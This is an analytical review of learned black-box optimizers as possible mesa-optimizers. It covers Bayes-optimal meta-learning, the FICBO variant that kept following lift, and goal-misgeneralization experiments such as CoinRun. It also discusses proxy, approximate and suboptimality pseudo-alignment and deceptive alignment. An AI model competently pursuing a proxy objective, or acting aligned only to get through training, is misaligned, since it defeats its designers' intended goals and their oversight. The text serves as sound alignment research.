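Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using tasks simple enough that the best strategy is known. In ten tasks, a recurrent network observed a random sequence, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias, and predicted each next element. In four others, the network played a two-armed bandit. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights.

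For the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the optimal ones. For the bandit tasks, they compared average rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact solution. Networks trained on the same task behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behavior.

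Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the networks and the exact solutions remember. An optimal predictor of coin flips needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, its probability for heads is

(heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

The optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, and it predicts heads with probability 3/5 in both cases. The researchers trained a small additional network to translate memory states between the trained network and the optimal predictor, then checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. Translating the trained network's states into the optimal predictor's worked very well. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the trained network also stores information it doesn't need, such as the order of the flips, so one optimal state corresponds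 to several of the trained network's states.

This internal evidence is weaker than the behavioral evidence. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the optimal ones well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history, so its state is a good record of the past without any learning.

The tasks were also very small, and the approximation can get worse as problems grow, as it did for RL² on larger bandits. Mikulik and colleagues say that their conclusion holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. For black-box optimization in several dimensions, nobody can compute the exact optimal policy for comparison. The Bayes-optimal account is therefore best treated as a good first guess about what a trained optimizer does, not as an established description.

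### A prior that looks like a preference

In one of the prediction tasks, the coins came up heads one time in six on average. The optimal probability for heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 6), so after three heads in a row a well-trained network still assigns tails a probability of 5/9. It would assign heads the higher probability only after five heads in a row. Someone who tested this network on an ordinary coin, without knowing about its training, might think it preferred tails.

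The performance of most of Chen and colleagues' networks depended on how smooth the test functions were. A prior that no longer fit could also explain this, without assuming that the networks had a goal other than the intended one.

The next example separates the two explanations. Four candidates have side signals u of 0, 1, 2 and 3, where u could be, for example, a quick estimate of a candidate's efficacy. On 95% of the training functions, f = u. On the other 5% the signal is reversed, so f = 3 − u. Measurement noise has standard deviation 1, and the optimizer can query each candidate only once.

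Compare two optimizers. A believer wants high values of f, starts with the training odds, and queries the candidate with the highest expected value. A seeker wants high values of u and queries the remaining candidate with the highest u, whatever the results. Both start with u = 3. Suppose the measurement returns 0. If u tracks f, the true value is 3 and the reading is off by three standard deviations. If the signal is reversed, the reading is exactly right. The reading is therefore e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 times as likely if u tracks f as it is if the signal is reversed, and

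odds that u tracks f = (0.95 / 0.05) × 0.011 ≈ 0.21

This is a probability of about 0.17. The believer's expected value is now about 0.83 × 3 = 2.5 for the candidate with u = 0 and only 0.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.2 for the one with u = 2, so it queries u = 0, while the seeker queries u = 2.

The table shows the full order of queries for different priors when the signal is in fact reversed and every measurement happens to be exact.

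| Optimizer | Belief that u tracks f after the first result | Order of queries, by u |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, prior 0.95 | 0.17 | 3, 0, 1, 2 |
| Believer, prior 0.99 | 0.52 | 3, 2, 0, 1 |
| Believer, prior 0.999 | 0.92 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Believer, prior 1 | 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Seeker of u | None needed | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

If the believer's prior on the wrong rule is 1, it always makes the same choices as the seeker, however many candidates there are. With a prior of 0.999, their choices would differ in a longer run, but four candidates are too few. The believer still gives the wrong rule a probability of 0.80 when only one candidate is left and there is no choice to make. Training can't favor one over the other if u tracks f on every training function, because both earn the same reward.

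### A network trained on unreliable signals

*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) comes close to running this example on a real network. Its system, FICBO, receives a pool of candidates, each with a side signal that might come from an expert, a simulator that needs little compute or a rough model. The network has the signal for every candidate from the start but gets measured values only for those it queries, so it has to infer how reliable the signal is by comparing the two.

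FICBO trains on synthetic functions, with 200 candidates and 10 to 20 queries per run. Each query earns a reward equal to the amount by which its result beats the best so far. A shared transformer feeds two output heads. The policy head is trained on this reward, and its scores for the candidates determine the next query. The inference head is trained to predict the value of f at each candidate accurately, with uncertainty.

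How the researchers generate the signal determines what the network can learn about trusting it. They used two designs. In the additive design, the target function combines two random functions:

f = ((1 − w) f_1 + w f_2) / √((1 − w)² + w²), with w between 0.25 and 1

The signal comes from f_2 alone, so it is informative but incomplete, and less useful when w is small. In the mixture design, f is the sum of three random functions. The signal weights these functions differently, may omit some, and may include up to five others unrelated to f. In both designs, the researchers then distort some of the signals with noise, constant shifts, and smooth or local errors. In 5% of training batches, they replace the signal with an unrelated function.

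Blumer and colleagues first tested FICBO on 13 standard functions, giving it a signal from a source that had access to only one of the input dimensions. Cumulative regret averaged 2.5 for the mixture version and 3.3 for the additive version. It averaged 3.7 for following the signal alone, 8.5 for a similar network without the signal, and 12.2 for random search.

The practical tasks included two versions of an airfoil problem. The optimizer chooses a wing section's thickness, curvature and angle to the airflow, and the target is the ratio of lift to drag. The signal is a less accurate simulation of that ratio in Airfoil Small, and lift alone in Airfoil Lift. Lift keeps rising with the angle until the wing stalls, but drag starts rising rapidly earlier, so the best ratio is at about 5 to 7 degrees. An optimizer that follows lift will choose angles that are too steep.

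Two other tasks used natural but imperfect signals. One was to choose a neural-network design for a hard image-recognition task, given each design's accuracy on an easier task. The other was to maximize the yield of an intermediate product in a chemical reactor, given the fraction of the starting material consumed. The fraction consumed is a misleading signal because the intermediate product reacts further if the reaction runs too long.

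To see how FICBO used the signals, the researchers counted how many of the network's five highest-scored candidates were also among the five with the highest signal. On Airfoil Small, the overlap stayed almost complete. On Airfoil Lift, it collapsed within a few queries, as it would for a believer with a moderate prior. On the image task, it declined more gradually.

On the reactor task, the overlap was near zero almost from the start, but this is weak evidence of distrust. With the study's rate constants, the reaction consumes nearly all the starting material over most of the temperature range, so many candidates have almost the same signal and which five rank highest is nearly arbitrary.

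### The variant that kept following lift

The researchers also trained variants with different signals. The table gives the average cumulative regret over 100 runs of 30 queries each. Lower is better, and the worst possible total is 30 because the regret at each step lies between 0 and 1.

| Optimizer | Airfoil Small | Airfoil Lift |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixture design | 0.020 | 3.6 |
| Mixture design, no distortions in training | 0.029 | 10.4 |
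| Additive variant, signal from f_2 | 0.038 | 5.2 |
| Additive variant, signal from f_2, no distortions | 0.032 | 7.0 |
| Additive variant, signal from the full objective f | 0.021 | 24.6 |
| Following the signal alone | 0.020 | 24.2 |
| Random search | 12.7 | 12.7 |

One variant trained on signals generated from the full objective f instead of from f_2. It did very well on Airfoil Small, but on Airfoil Lift it scored 24.6, almost twice as bad as random search and about the same as the 24.2 from following lift alone. That difference is well within the noise, since the standard deviation between runs was more than 5. The comparable variant, with signals from f_2, scored 5.2, and it did much better than random search even when it trained without any distortions. Incomplete signals in training apparently mattered more than distorted ones.

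Blumer and colleagues interpret the failure as over-trust, in which a network trained on overly reliable signals kept relying on one that was wrong. But one would also expect this score from a network that had learned to seek high signals. High signals and high values of f nearly always went together in training, and Airfoil Lift separated them, much as Hubinger's side-channel experiment separates an observed reward from the original one. Researchers call a similar pattern in game-playing agents goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

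The Bayes-optimal account also doesn't explain over-trust as simply as it may seem to. This variant trained with the distortions, so the signal was unrelated to f in about 5% of its training batches, and its training therefore did not justify complete trust. In the four-candidate example, a believer with a prior of 0.95 changed course after a single bad result, and this network had 30 queries in which to do so.

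At least two explanations would reconcile the result with over-trust. One is that training never reached the Bayes-optimal policy. If the signal ranks candidates well on nearly all training functions, querying the candidate with the highest signal gets most of the available reward, and the rare failures create only weak pressure to learn a more complicated policy. Another is that lift matched none of the kinds of bad signal in training. Lift is related to f, because lift and the ratio rise together at small angles and diverge only at larger ones. The network may not have learned a response to that pattern, and the theory does not cover such a case.

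### A test that could tell

FICBO's inference head can show what the network predicted for the steep, high-lift designs as bad results came in. If it kept predicting high ratios for them, the network had a wrong belief. If the predictions fell and the policy head kept choosing those designs anyway, the policy was following lift despite the information available to it. The study also describes a second mode, in which expected improvement or an upper confidence bound, calculated from the inference head's predictions, chooses the queries instead of the policy head. If this mode brought the failed variant's regret on Airfoil Lift down to around 5, the predictions were good enough and the policy head was at fault. If regret stayed near 24, the predictions were probably at fault too.

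Blumer and colleagues ran the second mode with the mixture version on the standard functions, where it did about as well as the policy head (2.7 and 2.8 for the two rules, against 2.5). They do not report results in this mode for the variant that failed. The test would also need a small change to their version, so that it uses the predictions alone. Their version multiplies each candidate's score by a factor that grows with its signal. The factor fades during the run, but until then it would favor high-lift designs even if the predictions were perfect.

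A mismatch between the heads would still leave some doubt. The two heads read the same transformer separately, and the policy head doesn't receive the inference head's predictions, so the policy might depend on a different and less accurate estimate of f. The chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied had a similar split between its evaluations and its moves. A more convincing test would be to change the transformer's internal estimate of f for the high-lift designs and check whether the policy's choices change with it.

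A simpler test needs no access to the network's internals. The experimenter could start the run with a history of several dozen measurements in which the ratio falls as lift rises. A network with a strong but uncertain belief in the signal should eventually stop following it, while a network that seeks lift should continue. But continuing would not prove that the network seeks lift, because a network that trusted the signal completely would also continue, as would one that had never learned to use such evidence.

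### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

The ambiguity is much more general than this case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior when it may plan badly. They proved that behavior does not determine a unique split into a reward function and a planning algorithm that turns the reward into actions. For example, a system that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes the negative of that reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not solve the problem, and neither does a reasonable preference for simpler explanations. Acting on some of the remaining explanations would lead to very bad results. They conclude that an observer has to add "normative" assumptions that cannot come from observation.

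Their theorem is about rewards and planning, and mistaken beliefs count as part of the planning. A short calculation shows the corresponding problem for beliefs and goals directly. Let U(f) be the average score that a search strategy gets on the function f, and let c(f) be any positive number. Then

Σ_f P(f) U(f) = Σ_f [P(f) / c(f)] × [c(f) U(f)]

The left side is the expected score for an optimizer with prior P. The right side describes an optimizer with a different prior, P(f)/c(f) rescaled to sum to 1, whose objective weights results on f by c(f). Both optimizers rank all strategies in the same order, so the same queries are best for both after every history.

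In the four-candidate example, the believer with a prior of 0.95 behaves exactly like an optimizer that assigns the two rules equal probability but gives 19 times as much weight to the values it finds when u tracks f. New evidence doesn't make their behavior differ, because each result multiplies both optimizers' odds by the same factor.

The same equivalence applies to training. Doubling the weight of a function's score has the same effect on the base objective as including that function twice as often. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar method, in which designers could make a network more cautious by changing how often each function appears in training, depending on how well the network does on it. This changes the network's prior, and thereby its attitude to risk, which most people would call part of its goals.

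The networks that stopped exploring around their thirtieth query are another example. Such a network might assume that the run is about to end, or it might give no weight to later results. No training run continued past the horizon, so training could not favor one over the other.

An experimenter can still draw conclusions by adding assumptions. One natural assumption is that a formulation with an efficacy of 80 is worth the same whichever function produced it, which rules out the optimizer that gives one case 19 times as much weight. For FICBO, another is that the inference head's output is a belief, since training rewarded it for accuracy. These assumptions are reasonable, but they come from the experimenter, not from the network's choices.

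### Whether evidence corrects the error

One reply is that the difference matters even if it is hard to detect, because evidence corrects beliefs but not goals. An optimizer that merely overestimates a signal should learn from bad results, while one that has the signal as its goal will use the same results only to find more of it.

For an ideal Bayesian predictor, there is a limit on how much a wrong prior can cost. Ortega and colleagues cite a standard bound that depends on P(f), the prior probability of the true function. Measure each prediction's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Then, over a whole run,

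extra loss compared with knowing f ≤ −ln P(f)

The limit is 3.0 if the prior probability of a reversed signal is 0.05, and 6.9 if it is 0.001, so a stronger prejudice raises the limit but the total is still bounded. If the prior probability is zero, there is no limit, because no amount of evidence can raise it. The reply therefore works only for errors that have nonzero probability under the prior, and training determines which errors those are.

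A learned optimizer's memory starts fresh on each new problem, so it loses whatever it learned about a misleading signal. For example, an optimizer that relies too heavily on lift will rely on it just as much at the start of the next wing section, even if lift misled it on the last one. Lasting correction requires further training or a system that carries its history from one problem to the next.

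The variant that failed on Airfoil Lift did not correct itself enough within its 30 queries to do better than following lift alone. For an engineer limited to 30 measurements, a belief that changes too slowly would have been as harmful as a wrong goal. Knowing which of the two was at fault would matter more if the engineer could take more measurements, because results that contradict the signal could help an optimizer that trusts it too much but would not redirect one that seeks lift.

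Training with incomplete signals cut regret on Airfoil Lift from 24.6 to 5.2 when the signal came only from f_2, but the improvement doesn't show whether the original policy had a wrong belief or a wrong goal. If the policy believed the signals were more reliable than they were, this training would have taught it to trust them less. If it simply sought high signals, this training would have lowered its reward and so selected against it.

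## The argument that trained optimizers support inner-alignment worries

An optimizer that keeps recommending steep wings wastes thirty measurements and does little other harm. Such failures interest AI safety researchers because they might arise when designers reward one thing and training produces a capable optimizer that pursues another. The argument that more capable systems could fail in the same way has three premises.

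1. Training on varied tasks favors models that search at run time, that is, while in use.
2. Training selects models by their outputs, so it leaves the internal objective unspecified.
3. Outside the training conditions, the internal objective can part from the base objective while the model stays competent.
4. So capable systems trained on varied tasks may pursue objectives that nobody intended.

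Hubinger and colleagues made all of these claims in 2019, almost entirely on theoretical grounds, and called their work speculative. Other researchers have since tested parts of the argument, mostly on agents that play simple games. Learned black-box optimizers are another useful test because few systems train on more varied tasks.

### Why varied tasks might favor search

Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect the need to grow with the variety of the tasks, and they illustrate why with a small model. It measures optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the space of options. Training has P bits to spend on N tasks, each of which requires a completely different policy. It can spend c(x) bits on building a network that performs x bits of search whenever it meets a task, and the remaining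 P − c(x) bits on tuning the network's behavior directly. The tuning has to cover all N tasks, so each task gets only a share of it, while the search is available in full every time. The optimization power applied to each task is therefore

(P − c(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P = 100 and c(x) = x². The total then rises with x until x reaches N/2 or the budget runs out at x = 10, whichever comes first.

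| Number of tasks N | Best x | Bits per task from tuning | Total bits per task | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two tasks, search adds almost nothing. With 100 tasks, tuning alone would supply one bit per task, and search supplies ten.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on N, on the grounds that a search algorithm is much the same in any environment. Another is that no two tasks share a policy, which is doubtful for learned black-box optimizers. Meindl and colleagues trained ZeroShotOpt on 1.6 million functions, and tuning would be useless if each needed its own policy. But functions drawn from similar Gaussian processes have enough in common that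 a rule such as "stay near the best point, with an occasional long step" helps on nearly all of them, so the effective N could be quite small.

The model also assumes that training can reach the best x. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. A simple way to include this is to add a fixed number of bits whenever the network does any search. If search requires 60 bits on top of x², the best choice is no search until N reaches 16.

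### The objection from fixed computation

Hubinger and colleagues' second reason to expect search is that it compresses a policy. A program that finds a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through a long one. Training tends to favor simple models, so it might favor models that search.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Human programmers want short programs and usually have computing time to spare, so they often write search algorithms. Gradient descent adjusts parameters rather than shortening a program, and the designers have already fixed the size of the computation, for example at 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation a network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. On this argument, training should produce a diffuse bundle of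 heuristics, much as Hobbhahn and Peigné expect.

In the model, this objection amounts to a low ceiling on x. If the network has room for only 2 bits of search, it can pick the best of four candidates. With 100 tasks, the best x is still the full 2 bits, but the total falls from 10 bits to about 3. Some search is therefore still better than none, and designers who want better results have a reason to raise the ceiling. They have raised it for language models, which now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

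The essay also makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where a network loses little by searching. The Sokoban network, which compares routes internally, fits this exception fairly well. Black-box functions vary in how much regularity they have, so heuristics help a lot on a smooth function but less on a rapidly oscillating one.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best, while John Wentworth, who replied to the essay, uses it for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Wentworth's definition would include most learned black-box optimizers, whatever they compute internally. In the discussion of the essay, its author raised the possibility that the network in the game program AlphaZero, which learns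 from the results of a tree search, might generalize wrongly in the ways that a search does, even though the network probably does not search. The same could be true of ZeroShotOpt, which learned from the records of Bayesian optimizers.

### Learning that nobody asked for

Some researchers think that run-time optimization arises whether or not designers want it. Hubinger and colleagues cite *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, in which Wang and colleagues trained a network much like RL² and concluded that it had acquired its own learning procedure. Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist who co-wrote that study, later said that when a system with a memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, a second learning algorithm will emerge in its activations, even if nobody set out to build one.

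Conjecture argues that most reinforcement learning meets such conditions by default, and calls the result "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings". Even the need for a memory excludes few agents, because an agent with no internal memory can learn to use its surroundings as one, much as a person leaves a book open to mark the page.

But learning from early results is weak evidence that a policy searches. Only a policy that learns this way can earn a high reward in a bandit task, so someone who knew nothing about the network could predict that successful training would produce one. An observer cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the policy also searches.

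There is now more reason to think that training can find powerful learning algorithms, even though people invented almost every one in wide use. Lehman (2025) describes work in *Nature* by Oh and colleagues, whose algorithm produced a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning method. But they were looking for such a method, so their success does not show that one would arise when no one is looking for it.

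### What selection by outputs leaves open

The second premise is easier to argue for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight behave identically, so training cannot favor either. The delay does carry information, since the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but training can use that information only if it leads the two agents to act differently.

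Designers of learned black-box optimizers can vary the training to rule out unintended objectives better than almost anyone, because they can generate as many functions as they like and know the right answer for each. But this variety rules out an unintended objective only if it favors different behavior from the intended one on at least some of the training functions.

*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) is a good example. Earlier learned optimizers had failed beyond the problem they trained on, so this one trained on a deliberately varied collection. Yet its designers gave nearly every problem the same best value, zero. Imagine a black-box optimizer that maximizes and trains on functions with this property. Every value y that it observes is zero or less, and for such values

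y = −|y|

so "as high as possible" and "as close to zero as possible" are the same objective. On a drug whose efficacy ranges from 0 to 100, an optimizer with the second objective would look for the least effective formulation. Nothing suggests that the 2017 optimizer, which trains other models with gradients, learned anything like this. Adding a different constant to each function would remove the ambiguity, but a designer would first have to notice it.

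When several objectives fit the training equally well, something else determines which one a network learns. Training might strongly favor the right objective even though, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the wrong ones far outnumber it. They also give two better, more specific arguments. The first is that a proxy, meaning a stand-in that usually goes along with the base objective, can save computation at run time. For example, children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, without having to work out how an injury would affect their chances of having descendants. The second is that a network can learn a proxy first, because pursuing the base objective may require understanding how the proxy relates to it as well as how to obtain the proxy.

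The saving in computation also affects the objection from fixed computation. Hubinger and colleagues call a limit on run-time computation a "double-edged sword" because it makes search less likely but makes any model that does search more likely to use proxies.

Training can also strengthen a trait that the reward ignores, as the Price equation predicts. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a simple simulated policy for one quality of its actions, and a second trait correlated with that quality also became more common. Correlation with reward is not enough, however, because the trait could not become more common if none of the available actions had it.

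### Three ways to look aligned

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if it scores well in training but has an objective that differs from the base objective outside training. They describe three main kinds, and each has a plausible version among learned optimizers.

In proxy alignment, the model pursues a quantity that rises with the base objective during training. An optimizer trained only on wings at small angles, where lift and the lift-to-drag ratio rise together, could score well on the ratio by seeking lift. Given the full range of angles, it would tilt the wing well past the angle that gives the best ratio. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a cleaning robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as long as floors are the easiest source of dust, but may turn to the soil in a potted plant when it finds one.

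Approximate alignment occurs when the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. A small network might be unable to distinguish efficacies less than five points apart. This would hardly matter on training functions that range from 0 to 100, but if a new drug's formulations all scored between 80 and 84, the network would have almost no information for choosing among them.

In suboptimality alignment, a model does well only because of a weakness. Suppose an instrument falsely reads 100 in one narrow band of settings, and an optimizer is trained on runs of ten queries. Training scores the optimizer by true efficacy, but the optimizer searches for high readings. It seldom finds the band in ten queries, so it scores well and gets little training to distrust such readings. With 500 queries, it will probably find the band and stay there, so the stronger search leads to a worse outcome.

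### Agents that kept their skills and lost the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents on video games in which a program generated a new layout for each level, but one feature of each game stayed constant during training and changed at test time.

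| Game | Constant in training | Change at test time | Agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, with a yellow line | Reward for reaching the line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
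| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In Keys and Chests, a game Barnett proposed, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Collecting every key had been a good strategy when keys were scarce, but the agent kept collecting them all when half were useless.

Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following a fixed rule without any goal. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when an agent went to the place where its goal had been in training, but only 0.07 when an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so they relied on observation for the video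 games.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often. The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

The researchers also found that a single training run can produce two different wrong targets. Their agents included a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The critic's estimates, like the chess network's evaluations, predicted the agent's behavior poorly.

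These results only partly support the third premise. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their agents were feedforward networks that may have learned just a habit of moving right, with no internal objective. The experiments therefore show that an agent can act skillfully while appearing to pursue the wrong goal, but they do not show whether the objective of an internal search can go wrong in the same way. This seems likely, because the second premise applies both to agents that search and to agents that act from habit.

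### How rare the revealing cases can be

Although 2% of levels can be enough to correct a wrong goal, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can fail to correct one. Let α be the share of training levels on which the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Training never reaches the best possible score exactly. If it stops within ε of the best score and α is no larger than ε, the result can be an agent that pursues only the proxy. For example, training that gets within 0.02 of the best score can still produce an agent that pursues a proxy that fails on 1% of levels. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

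An alternative to maximizing the agent's average score is to minimize its worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. A second program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent is a mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the program supplies mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. A second theorem shows that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels, if it can observe the whole level.

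Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches on three kinds of maze, with α between 0.001% and 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α was about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. The most advanced regret-based method edited difficult levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every positive α tested. But when the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests. If no training level separated the two goals, the method helped only when its edits could create such a level.

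To use this approach, designers of learned black-box optimizers could measure an optimizer's gap from the maximum, which they know for every synthetic function, but a large gap may only mean that the function is hard. A program that chooses the worst case could pick a flat function with one spike too narrow for any optimizer to find reliably in fifty queries. The optimizer should instead be compared with the best one that does not know the function, but nobody can calculate that optimizer's performance in several dimensions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents that cannot observe everything, but the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that even the best policy cannot avoid.

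### Learned optimizers on unfamiliar functions

If the argument holds for learned optimizers, some of them should fail on unfamiliar functions by competently pursuing the wrong objective, but most documented failures look more like poor search.

DEDDQN (2019), which uses a trained network to choose the moves of a hand-written evolutionary algorithm, has done both very well and very badly. When *MetaBox-v2* (2025) compared many optimizers on new functions similar to the training functions, learned optimizers had the best result on 14 of 16, and DEDDQN ranked first on average. *Symbol* (2024) tested optimizers on realistic tasks, including protein docking, that differed from the training functions in dimension and run length. On these tasks, DEDDQN and another learned optimizer, Meta-ES, could do worse than random search. Symbol's own learned optimizer performed about as well as SMAC on the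 same tasks, so such failures are not inevitable.

An optimizer that gets stuck in one poor region will score below random search, which keeps sampling other regions. A score below random search might therefore mean either that the optimizer got stuck or that it is pursuing a different objective.

Instability can be even more misleading. According to *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, networks that train other networks often become unstable on unfamiliar tasks, even after training on thousands of tasks. A simple example is a hill f(x) = −½hx², where h is the curvature. A rule that moves uphill by 1.5 times the slope changes x to (1 − 1.5h)x. Each step halves the distance to the peak on training hills with h = 1, but doubles it on a steeper hill with h = 2. Starting from x = 1 on the steeper hill, the optimizer moves to −2, 4 and −8, and f falls from −1 to −4, −16 and −64. Someone who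 recorded only the values of f might conclude that the optimizer was minimizing f, although every step was in the uphill direction but too long.

*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) followed two optimizers as they trained on a single task. At first they also improved on a task they had not trained on, until they beat the standard methods on both. They then overfitted to the training task. Generalization depended more on the details of training than on the optimizer's architecture.

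The learned evolution strategy of Lange and colleagues is a counterexample because it generalized well to more dimensions and longer runs than it was trained on. It weighs candidates without receiving their locations, so it could not have learned where maxima usually lie, which rules out a class of possible proxies.

Optimizers that receive locations could learn to favor particular ones. Two of the functions that *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* took from the literature, Ackley and Matyas, have their minimum at the origin, and a network trained mainly on functions like these might learn to go there. An experimenter could test for this by shifting the function so that its minimum lies elsewhere. If the queries still gathered at the origin, the network would have learned to favor that location, since poor search alone would not draw queries to that point.

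| Case | What went wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DEDDQN and Meta-ES on realistic tasks | Could do worse than random search | Poor search |
| Optimizers for training networks, on unfamiliar tasks | Became unstable | Poor search |
| Optimizers trained on a single task | Improved on another task, then overfitted | Poor search |
| Chen and colleagues' networks after about 30 queries | Stopped exploring | A habit about the length of the run, from a wrong belief or a wrong goal |
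| The FICBO variant that kept following lift | Chose wings with high lift and a poor ratio | Competent pursuit of lift, from a wrong belief or a wrong goal |

The table probably understates how often learned optimizers find the wrong thing, because researchers usually report only the highest value of f an optimizer reached. That measure doesn't distinguish an optimizer that skillfully found something other than high values of f from one that searched badly.

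### Whether the premises work together

Even if each premise is plausible, they might not all hold for the same system. The task variety that favors search should also expose wrong objectives, because a proxy is less likely to survive training on many different tasks. A system trained on enough tasks to need search might therefore end up with the right objective.

This objection is weaker than it seems because training can vary in some respects and not in others. In CoinRun, every level had a new layout, which taught the agent to run and jump almost anywhere. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the varied layouts taught the agent nothing about the coin. An optimizer could likewise train on millions of different functions that all have a maximum of zero. The argument is most convincing when training varies the features that build skill but not those whose variation would reveal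 the goal. Designers often can't tell in advance which features are which.

For language models, more diversity might even strengthen an unintended objective, though the evidence from real models is mixed. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the diversity it needs to take over grows by about the same factor.

The premise about search is the least secure, but the conclusion doesn't entirely depend on it. The CoinRun agents competently pursued the wrong thing, although nobody has shown that they search. Search mainly affects how bad the results could be. A system that has only learned to run to the right can do little harm with that habit in a new setting, whereas one that searches could find extreme ways of achieving its objective that its designers never tried and that did not occur in training.

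## The argument that trained optimizers weaken inner-alignment worries

Learned black-box optimizers are among the most plausible mesa-optimizers anyone has built, and they do little harm, so perhaps mesa-optimization deserves less worry. A network that designs drug formulations, for example, has few extreme options to find, because it can only propose a formulation, receive a score and propose another. The argument has four premises.

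1. The designers requested the optimization, so the case is no evidence that optimizers arise unbidden.
2. The target comes from outside at run time, so the network holds no lasting goal about the world.
3. The network's options are points in a search space, and a failure usually costs a wasted query.
4. The network meets none of the conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues what training rewards only to get through training.

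### A requested optimizer with an outside target

The first premise is true of the sequence of queries, although nobody specified the calculation that produces each query. But the premise bears only on whether optimizers arise without being requested, not on which objective they acquire. Blumer and colleagues also requested an optimizer, and one variant of FICBO still followed lift when the target was the lift-to-drag ratio.

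The second premise is mostly right for networks that receive only locations and values. The lasting tendencies in their weights, such as an assumption about how smooth the function is, affect how they search but do not favor any particular state of the world.

This may not be reassuring because, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, a system can receive information about the base objective through its input without changing its own objective, and might use that information for some other purpose. However, a numerical optimizer receives values of f, not a description of what training rewards, and it would need to have another purpose that those values could serve. The second premise is therefore reassuring only if training gives the network no such purpose, which the fourth premise addresses.

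### When a query is more than a query

The third premise amounts to a limit on harm. If the worst permitted query does harm H, and the harms simply add up, then a run of T queries does at most

total harm ≤ T × H

whatever objective guides the network. Fifty failed syntheses at $2,000 each cost at most $100,000. The designers set this limit when they choose the search space, and they don't need to know anything about the network's internals to do so.

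The limit does not account for what people do with the answer. For example, a manufacturer that builds ten thousand wings to a bad design multiplies the harm from one bad recommendation. The limit also holds only if one query does not change the effects of the next.

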